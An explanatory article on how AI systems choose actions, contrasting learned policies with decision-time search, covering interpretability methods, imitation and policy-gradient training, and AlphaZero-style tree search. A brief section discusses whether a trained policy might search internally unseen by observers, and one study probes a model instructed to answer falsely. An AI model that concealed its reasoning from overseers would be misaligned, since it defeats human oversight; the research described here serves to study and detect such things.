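# Learned policies and search in AI decision-making: speed, opacity and what a system is "considering"

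## Two ways to choose an action

An artificial intelligence system that acts, whether by moving a chess piece or typing commands into a computer, has two basic ways to turn a description of its situation into an action. It can run a trained neural network once and take the action the network outputs. Or it can generate possible futures when it has to choose, compare them, and take the action that leads to the best one. Many systems do some of each. The mix affects how fast a system can act, and it matters to anyone who later wants to find out what the system was "considering".

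A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. A robot's policy might take in joint angles and speeds and return the force to apply at each motor. Any such rule counts, however it works inside, so a program that searches also has a policy. An *amortised policy* is stored in a trained neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training does the work of finding good actions, so each later decision takes only a *forward pass*, one run of the network from input to output.

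A *world model* is anything that predicts what follows an action. Examples include the rules of chess, a physics simulator, and a neural network that has learned to predict the next camera image. A *value estimate* is a number for how well things will probably turn out from a given situation or after a given action. A reward scores only the present step, so a chess move that captures nothing can still lead to a position of high value. *Search*, or decision-time planning, means using a world model to generate possible futures at the moment of choice and comparing them. When a search can't follow a future to its end, it uses a value estimate for the last situation it reached.

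### A junction with three payoffs

Suppose a vehicle reaches a junction. Turning left leads to a second junction, where one exit gives a reward of 5 and the other gives 0. Turning right leads to a reward of 3 whichever way the vehicle turns afterwards.

A search follows each route to its end and works backwards. The better exit on the left has a reward of 5, so turning left is worth 5, provided the vehicle then takes that exit. Turning right is worth 3, so the search selects left. The value of a first move depends on how good the later moves are. If a coin toss decided the turn at the second junction, turning left would be worth only 2.5 on average, less than turning right.

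An amortised policy also returns left. During training, the vehicle passed through the junction many times, and the training procedure adjusted the network until it output "left" when given the first junction as input. The payoffs influenced those adjustments, so neither the 5 nor the 3 needs to appear in the calculation at the time of the decision.

Now the 5 becomes a 1. At the next decision, the search finds 1 on the left and 3 on the right, so it returns right without any new training. The policy still has the same input and parameters, so it keeps returning left until someone retrains it.

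This result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the search's world model contains the new payoff. With an outdated model, the search makes the same mistake as the policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits decision-time planning with quick adaptation on the same condition. The second assumption is that the policy's only input is the location, which is why it fails to switch. A network that also receives the payoffs as input, and is trained on thousands of junctions with different numbers, may well return right the first time a 1 appears in that position. An observer who saw only the switch could not tell whether the network had compared two futures internally or had learned a shortcut that gives the same answer. Researchers have since tried to settle this question for a chess network.

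### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, set out this contrast in 2022 under the names *direct* and *amortised* optimisation. He took them from Bayesian statistics and wrote his formulas for that setting. For choosing actions they simplify. A direct optimiser computes:

direct action = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

Here s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the value that the search works out for taking action a in it, and "argmax" picks the action for which that value is largest. An amortised optimiser does its optimising earlier, in training, and afterwards merely evaluates the result:

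fitted θ = argmin over θ of the average over D of L(a, f(s; θ))

amortised action = f(s; fitted θ)

D is a dataset of situations paired with good actions, f is the network, θ stands for its parameters, and L is a penalty that grows as the network's output strays from the good action. The direct formula ranges over actions, for this one situation. The amortised formula ranges over parameters, for the whole dataset, and the fitting is over before the situation comes up. (A system that learns from rewards has no ready-made list of good actions and has to make do with stand-ins.)

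A program can use an argmax without searching. A network may output a score for every action, and a line of code may then pick the highest. The network computes these scores directly with fixed parameters, and the program doesn't have to generate what would follow each action.

Amortising, in this context, means spreading out computation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a system for modelling images of handwritten digits. A trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. A solver given more time can usually find better answers, though. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), notes that amortised estimates are in general worse than those an iterative method finds.

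### Why this is not the model-free/model-based distinction

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, already had two pairs of terms that sound much like Millidge's.

One pair of terms, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's widely used textbook, divides planning by when it happens. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes *decision-time planning* as running the world model forward from the current situation, computing value estimates for that situation, selecting a single action and then usually discarding the estimates. In *background planning*, the system uses simulated experience from the model to keep improving a stored value estimate across many situations, most of them not the current one, and looks up the stored value when it has to act. Decision-time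 planning is therefore direct optimisation, while a system that plans in the background acts in an amortised way.

The other pair is *model-based* and *model-free*. A model-based system has a world model, and a model-free one learns from its experience without one. Background planning is model-based but amortised, because it needs a world model yet acts from a stored result, so model-based is not the same as direct, and model-free is not the same as amortised.

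One example is Dreamer, a system for controlling simulated bodies. It learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences from that model, but it chooses each action by simply sampling from the policy, as *Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out. If an agent like this were at the junction and its world model took in the new payoff of 1, it would still turn left, but it could use the model to retrain its policy without driving the route again. Koul and colleagues added look-ahead search to Dreamer while it gathered experience. Across 20 control tasks, the modified agent generally learned more from the same amount of experience but needed more computing time per step.

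An earlier paper by Millidge, Seth and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), says that iterative methods (later called "direct") only "generally" correspond to model-based planning. It sorts algorithms along two separate axes: whether the optimisation happens afresh for each situation, and whether it yields a single-step policy or a whole plan. A system can therefore optimise a policy afresh for one situation, as certain control methods do. It could also learn to produce an entire sequence of actions from a single look at the situation. The paper found no algorithms in this last category, which it compared to the fixed action patterns of animals. Model-free agents may also plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence of an agent that plans internally although nobody gave it a world model.

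### One distinction or a spectrum

An early objection to Millidge was that direct and amortised optimisers are two ends of a spectrum rather than distinct kinds. Millidge expected advanced systems to combine them, and existing ones do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves and uses a trained network to judge the positions it reaches.

Amos defines the spectrum fairly precisely. A *fully amortised* model goes from situation to answer without using the objective, the function that scores answers. A *semi-amortised* model uses the objective, typically over several rounds. A simple one starts from a learned first guess and improves it in K small steps, each following the slope of the objective at the current guess. When K is zero, the answer is just the learned guess, and as K grows, more of the computation happens when the action is chosen. Alver and Precup describe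 a similar range within decision-time planning, from methods that only simulate a given policy in the model to methods that search exhaustively.

The junction shows that a system's position on this range can decide the outcome. A search that looks only one step ahead relies on a stored value estimate for the rest. After the payoff changes, it looks left, finds the second junction, uses the old estimate of 5 and turns left, repeating its training even though it searches. A search that looks two steps ahead reaches the 1 and turns right. So the objection seems right about whole systems, but the distinction remains useful for their parts, where one can ask how much a choice depends on futures generated after the situation arose and how much on numbers stored before it.

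### Claims about safety

Millidge drew the distinction because he thought it mattered for safety. He argued that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart without limit from its past behaviour, since it is constrained mainly by how much of the tree of possible futures it can search. An amortised policy has to generalise from its training data, and neural networks do not generalise arbitrarily far. Its behaviour should therefore stay close to what it did in training, and people should in principle be able to characterise that behaviour before deployment. He concluded that amortised systems are probably much safer.

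He argued for these claims but did not test them experimentally, so they are best treated as hypotheses, and there are reasons to doubt that they hold in general. Staying close to training makes the vehicle go left and collect 1 when it could have collected 3. "Close to the training data" is also a loose limit when the system generates its own data, as in reinforcement learning, where more computing power lets it explore more situations. A search can depart from the training data without limit only if it considers every possible action. In one of Koul and colleagues' versions, 100 of the 150 candidate actions at each step came from the learned proposals and 50 were random. Without the random actions, such a search could stray only as far as the learned proposals allowed.

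The largest assumption is that a trained policy does not search within its forward pass. Millidge thought such a search would be hard for networks with a fixed number of layers, but he did not rule it out. If it happens, a system that looks amortised from outside could have some of the reach of a direct optimiser. Behaviour alone may not reveal this, so researchers have to examine the network's internals.

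### Four ways to look inside a network

A search can leave a list of the futures it generated, which a programmer can print, but a forward pass leaves only *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out what these numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Research on planning often uses four of its methods.

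A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each record with the fact in question (say, whether the turn after next is to the left) and train the probe to predict the label, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new inputs, the fact is *decodable* at that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early example, and warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing something already present. This is a real danger when probing for look-ahead, because a large enough probe on a chess network might work out some of the future moves itself.

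*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to see whether the output depends on them. Suppose a network takes a map of the junction as input, and researchers have one map with the 5 and another with the 1. They run the network on the map with the 1, but replace the activations at one place with those recorded from the map with the 5. If the output changes from right to left, the choice depends on information carried at that place. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Each result holds only for the set-up tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier findings that results can vary substantially with the choice of metric and method, and that patching does not completely explain the algorithm. Patching one place at a time can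 also miss effects that arise only when two places change together. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both places changed at once.

In *ablation*, researchers remove part of a network's activity by setting some activations to zero or to an average, or by subtracting one feature's contribution, and then let the forward pass continue. It is a natural follow-up to probing, because researchers can remove the information a probe detects and see whether behaviour changes. But damage to almost any part of a network may spoil its output, so a good ablation includes controls, such as removing a random part of the same size and checking that the output still makes sense.

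*Steering* adds a chosen vector, a list with one number per activation, to a network's activations to push its behaviour in a given direction. The vector is usually the difference between the network's activations under two contrasting conditions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that directions found by probes can also be used. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a study with 190 participants in which steering strengthened target emotions in a language model's text. Such results show that a direction can change the output, but not whether the network relies on that direction without steering.

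### Why decodable information may go unused

A network computes its activations from its input, so they retain much of the information in that input, including information that later layers don't use. If the map shows a 5 on the left, a probe may recover the 5 from the activations merely because the map showed it, even if the policy never used it to choose an action. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore makes a comparison with what could be reconstructed from the input part of its test. It also cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task.

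Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a language model's activations and what affects the model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when labelling factual statements true or false, and used an existing probe that could read truth-related information from its activations. They split those activations into thousands of features and ranked the features twice, by how strongly the probe read them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

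The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the data and ran the ablations on the other half, with random features still at 1%. The ordering therefore seems more reliable than the headline figure. This is also a demanding case because the probe's overall direction was already known to affect the model's answers. Even so, most of the features the probe read most strongly were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

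Models also differ in how strongly the information that can be read from them affects their predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the link between a concept and its parent category was readable in all four language models tested. In two Llama models, the directions that carried the link also had a fairly strong influence on which word came next. In Qwen3 14B, the link was often about as easy to read, but the directions only weakly influenced the model's predictions.

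## How a policy is learned directly

The vehicle at the junction could have learned to output "left" by copying a driver who knew the route, or by driving and collecting rewards. Today's large language models learn both ways.

In the methods below, the network computes a score for each action, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there are only two actions and their scores are equal, each gets a probability of 0.5. Raising one action's score lowers the probabilities of the others. The notation π(a|s) means the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s.

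### Copying an expert

*Behaviour cloning* starts from a record of an expert at work, a long list of situations paired with the action the expert took in each. The record contains no rewards. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss, averaged over the list:

loss = −log π(a|s)

If the network gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.3 it is 1.2, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts all of them slightly to lower it. Nobody has to write down what makes an action good, which helps when that is hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

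Suppose that expert drivers turned left at the junction on 70 trips out of 100. A network that outputs 0.99 for left does well on those 70 trips but has a large loss on each of the other 30, for an average loss of 1.39. Outputting exactly 0.7 gives the lowest possible average, 0.61. In general, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising a standard measure of the gap between the network's probabilities and those in the data, as *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains. So the network stores an estimate of how often the expert takes each action in each kind of situation. The drivers may have turned left because of the 5, but their reasons are not in the data.

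### Predicting the next token

Developers first train a language model such as GPT to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The loss is again −log of a probability, this time the probability the network gave to the token that came next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action adds the token to the text. A GPT-style model is therefore a policy over tokens. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a phrase with a probability of 0.18.

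The "expert" here is everyone who wrote the training text, including people who disagreed with each other and people who were wrong. They weren't demonstrating how to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes a model that has only been through this stage: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given one exam question, such a model may well produce another, since questions follow one another in exam papers.

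### Learning from rewards

A *policy gradient* method needs no expert. The system samples an action from its own policy and receives a reward, and training then makes that action more or less likely. Ronald Williams published the basic version, REINFORCE, in 1992:

new θ = θ + η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

As before, θ stands for the parameters. The step size is η, the reward is r, and the *baseline* b is a reference level, often an average of past rewards. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

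*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the same method, without the baseline, as the loss −log π(a|s) multiplied by the rewards that followed. This is the cloning loss, except that the actions are the system's own and each is weighted by the rewards that came after it.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the softmax version of the rule, which we can use to work through one update by hand. The example has two actions, and their scores are the only parameters. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1. The system samples the first action and receives a reward of 1.

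first score = 0 + (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

second score = 0 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25

new probability of the first action = e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.62

The second action's probability drops to 0.38, although the system did not try that action or estimate what it would have earned. It might have earned 10. The calculation compared the reward only with the baseline. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that an agent usually can't see the rewards of all actions at once and has to work from samples. The system finds out what the second action earns only when it happens to sample it, which will happen soon at a probability of 0.38 but could take a very long time at 0.001.

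The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose the second action always earns 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the first score rises by 0.25 whichever action the system samples. Without a baseline, it rises by 0.5 if the system samples the first action and not at all if it samples the second, so the average rise is the same but single updates are less reliable. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that, in general, the baseline multiplies a term that averages to zero, so it affects the variance of the updates but not their average direction.

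Rewards often arrive only at the end of a long sequence. In the simplest training method, a language model that writes 1,000 tokens and gets the right answer becomes more likely to write every one of them, including any that were useless or mistaken. It takes many attempts for training to favor the useful tokens over the rest.

### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning has a weakness that does not show up in its training loss. The network learns from situations that the expert reached, but once it is in use, its own actions determine which situations come next. If the network is driving a car, a slightly wrong turn can lead to a road that no demonstration covered, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

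*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on how much worse a policy trained by imitation can perform than the expert it imitates. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert reaches, the task lasts T steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. Then the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT². If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limit would be εT.

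With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT is 1 and εT² is 100. A policy can't lose more than 100 steps in a 100-step task, so the εT² bound rules nothing out at these values. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 63%. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the policy loses 37 steps on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for a milder case, which gives about 29 mistakes. The formula matches a process in which a second error can undo the first.

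The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. If ε = 0.0001 and a mistake spoils every later step, the policy loses about half a step on average over 100 steps and about two over 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts with ordinary cloning. Then the learned policy acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The labelled situations go into the dataset, a new policy learns from all of it, and the cycle repeats. The network thus gets examples of how to recover from the sort of mistakes it makes.

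The guarantee becomes roughly uεT, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on situations that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is still 0.01 and the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the main term is 3 instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. DAgger also needs an expert available to answer questions about situations the expert would never have got into. The tests used a kart-racing game, with a human as the expert, and Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert, which was an early case of training a network on the results of planning.

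### What later work changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the poor scaling implied by the quadratic bound was partly a product of how people had measured error. Many researchers read the bound as showing that cloning must scale badly to long tasks. The paper measures the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, rather than counting errors step by step. The two follow the same path until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the learner's. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the largest total reward available. If the chance of any departure in 100 steps is 0.01 and each step is worth at most 1, the expected loss is at most 1.

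That does not help a policy that errs on 1% of steps, which still departs from the expert in about 63% of runs. Foster and colleagues proved that training with the −log π(a|s) loss lowers the guaranteed upper limit on this whole-run figure as the number of demonstrations grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. Earlier analyses had used a cruder loss that only counts mismatches.

The proof requires that the network can represent the expert's policy and that the network's complexity does not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. When the expert acts partly at random, the guarantee is weaker, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed still grows with the square of the length. In the team's experiments, a simulated walker and a network playing the Atari game Beamrider did about as well, relative to the expert,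 on long runs as on short ones. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, errors grew with length, but so did the complexity of the network needed to represent the expert, which fits the theory.

The condition that the network can represent the expert probably doesn't hold for language, since a network of limited size is unlikely to capture the habits of everyone who has written text. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when this condition fails, errors from next-token training can again grow with length, even if the network could have represented a good approximation of the expert. In the worst case, any training objective that simply adds up a loss over tokens has this problem. They also showed that a different procedure could avoid it in principle, but is computationally impractical. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments consistent with this. Cloning got markedly worse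 with length and DAgger less so, and the main cause seemed to be a poor fit between network and expert, more than a shortage of demonstrations.

The problem is harder for robots, because motor forces vary continuously and a clone never gets them exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The proof uses a case where the demonstrations fit two different systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. This is a worst case for smooth, simple policies. Errors did not grow this way in the walker that Foster and colleagues tested, which also has continuous actions. In simulations of the hard case, errors shrank when the policy committed to several actions at a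 time.

Language models can also become less accurate because of their own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a model's record of its earlier turns and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the lower the accuracy. This was true of larger models too, but not of Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before they answer.

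### How language models combine these methods

A current language model is usually trained in several stages. The first is next-token prediction, which uses by far the most text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was trained on 33 trillion tokens in this stage. The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behaviour cloning on instructions paired with good responses. It turns a model that continues text into one that responds to instructions.

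Training on preferences and rewards comes next. In preference tuning, the model learns from people's choices between pairs of its answers. For other tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning, to avoid needing a learned judge whose errors might overwhelm the training signal.

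DeepSeek and the Mellum2 team used versions of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Unlike in the two-action example, training here compares alternatives, but it does so using the scores of finished answers. The network keeps only the adjusted parameters.

Some developers add a training stage called *on-policy distillation*, which resembles DAgger. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point. The teacher acts as the expert, and the situations it responds to come from the student's own output. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) connects the method to the earlier work of Ross and colleagues. Meta used it for a model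 meant to run on personal computers, and its report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), credits the method with teaching the model to recover when its text drifts off course. DeepSeek used it to merge more than ten specialist models into one.

Huang and colleagues point out that a teacher may be less reliable on a student's clumsy text than on its own. On-policy distillation also combines imitation with reward. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that its usual objective takes the form of a policy gradient, in which the student receives a reward for text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

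### What an output probability means

Suppose a chess network gives a knight move a probability of 0.3. If the program samples from the network's output, it will play the move about three times in ten in that position. Any further meaning of the number depends on how the network was trained.

If a network was trained to imitate human games, a probability of 0.3 for a move estimates how often players chose it in positions the network treats as similar. Some of those players may have examined the consequences carefully, but the network was trained only on the moves they chose. A move can be a blunder even if many players chose it. Likewise, a language model trained only to predict the next token may give a probability of 0.3 to a token that begins a false statement, because similar text often continues that way.

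Even this reading is wrong after policy-gradient training. The 0.62 in the worked example isn't a frequency in any data. It isn't a chance of success either, since the first action may earn 1 every time. *Policy Gradient Actor-Critic Methods* (2026), a set of McGill University lecture slides, distinguishes the action preferences that such a method stores from estimates of what each action is worth. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, while adding 5 to two value estimates would greatly change the prediction. The probabilities also don't show how much better one action is. If the first action always earned 1 and the second always earned 0.9, ideal training would continue until the first had nearly all the probability.

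Chance can also make a policy look more confident. In a variant of the two-action example, each action again starts at 0.5, but both always earn 1 and there is no baseline. After one update, the first action's probability is 0.73 if the system sampled it and 0.27 if it didn't. The average is still 0.5, but either way the policy now gives one action a higher probability than another that is exactly as good. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, sampling noise of this kind narrows a language model's output on average as it trains repeatedly on its own text. A probability of 0.95 after reinforcement learning may therefore be partly due to chance early in training.

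A probability of 0.3 on the knight move is thus a score. As in the junction example, the output alone can't show whether the network examined what the move would lead to.

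## How search picks an action

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has a network that gives two outputs for any position: a probability for each move and a value estimate for the player whose turn it is (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The program uses the probabilities as a first guess and then looks at where the moves lead, so it can play a move other than the one with the highest probability.

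A search could follow every route from the junction to its end, but it can't do this in chess. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to examine a small selection of these sequences.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each node is the position the move leads to. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P is the network's probability for the move, also called the *prior*. N is the number of times the search has gone through the move. Q is the average of the value estimates the search found after going through the move.

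The tree grows through repeated *simulations*, 800 per move during AlphaZero's training. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score (by the rule below) from node to node until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree as a new *leaf*, with a branch for each legal move.
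3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the leaf, which gives the priors for the new branches and a value estimate.
4. Backing up: it goes back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each N and including the new value in each Q.

The players alternate, so the program switches the point of view at each level. If values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a position worth 0.8 to one player is worth 0.2 to the other. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions, which evaluated a leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game. The first AlphaGo still used fast playouts alongside a value network, but its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts.

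Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule for AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero inherited:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is higher for moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search may have explored too little. A higher prior P makes the bonus larger. ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, so a move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves. Dividing by 1 + N shrinks the bonus each time the search visits the move itself. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q. Early in a search, the choice of move depends largely on the priors. After many visits, the bonuses are small and the choice depends mainly on Q.

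Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits from the current position, so √ΣN is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The next simulation goes through the second move, although the policy gave the first move twice the probability. If it reaches a leaf that the network values at 0.8 for the player at the root, the second move's average rises to (5 × 0.62 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.65. Its bonus drops to 0.27, so its score is about 0.92 and the following simulation goes through it again. If the network had valued the leaf at 0.2 instead, the average would have fallen to 0.55 and the score to 0.82, and the following simulation would have gone through the first move.

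When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which may not have the highest average. If the search stopped now, with visits of 10, 6 and 1 and averages of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.40, it would play the first move. If those averages stayed the same, the second move would overtake the first after roughly 40 simulations and would have about 635 of the visits after 800. Visits are more reliable than averages because a high average can come from a single overestimate, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

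To add variety during training, the program sometimes samples its move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a *temperature*. With τ = 1, visits of 10, 6 and 1 become probabilities of 59%, 35% and 6%. As τ approaches zero, the most visited move gets nearly all the probability. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and τ close to zero after that.

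### Averages and worst cases

Most strong chess programs before AlphaZero used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of a single leaf up to the root. If the evaluation of that leaf is badly wrong, so is the value at the root. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging the values of many leaves suits neural networks better, because the networks' errors tend to cancel out.

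Averaging can hide a single strong reply by the opponent. Suppose a move allows ten replies, of which nine leave the player with a value of 0.6 and one makes the player lose, for a value of 0. After one visit to each reply, the move's average is 0.54, but against a good opponent it is worth 0. The search also applies the selection rule to the opponent's choices, so it visits the losing line more and more often and the average falls. If the network gives that reply a very low prior, the program may run out of time before the average falls far enough. A similar problem may have contributed to AlphaGo's loss to the Go champion Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match.

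### MuZero's learned model

Programmers gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, runs nearly the same search without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three learned functions that replace the rules and the position. The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns action probabilities and a value estimate.

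A simulation selects actions as before. To expand the tree, the program calls the dynamics function instead of applying the rules as AlphaZero does. When it backs up the result, it adds the leaf's value to the rewards predicted along the path. The value of c grows slightly during a search, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

Training takes a stretch of real play and runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the actions the system took. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the value estimates match how things turned out, and the action probabilities match those the search produced at the time. This objective does not require a hidden state to describe the board or the screen. A node in MuZero's tree is therefore a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, which makes its tree harder to read than AlphaZero's.

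MuZero's model can also depart from the game in ways that a search using the exact rules could not. Only at the root does the program check which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

### The cross-entropy method

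Tree search works best when there is a list of separate moves to choose from. The force on a robot's motor can take any value in a range, so many planners for continuous actions sample whole sequences of actions instead. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out one widely used procedure, the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for each action.
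2. Sample N sequences from it.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and compute the cost of the result, such as its distance from the goal.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost.
5. Set the mean and spread to those of the K survivors, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner uses the final mean as its plan. For example, the plan might be a single action whose best value, unknown to the planner, is 0.8. The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and samples −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The two samples with the lowest cost are 0.5 and 0.9, so the next round has a mean of 0.7 and a spread of 0.2. This moves the mean most of the way to 0.8 without calculating a slope.

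A real case is much larger. In the Push-T benchmark, where the system pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, a plan has 25 actions with two coordinates each, or 50 numbers. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that samples 300 plans per round, keeps the best 30 and runs 30 rounds, so it simulates 9,000 attempts before the system moves. A related method, MPPI, updates the plan using all the samples, with exponential weights that depend on their costs (*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, 2026).

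Planners of this kind often carry out only the first part of a plan, observe the result and then plan again. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) do this in *LeWorldModel* because a learned model's errors accumulate over a long sequence of predicted steps.

### A policy alone or a policy with search

All these searches depend on what networks learned in training. AlphaZero's network supplies both the priors that steer the search and the value estimates at its leaves. TD-MPC2, a leading system for controlling simulated bodies, takes some of its candidate sequences from a learned policy, predicts only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value estimate for everything later. If MuZero runs a single simulation, it follows its policy network. So the practical comparison is between a policy on its own and the same policy with search.

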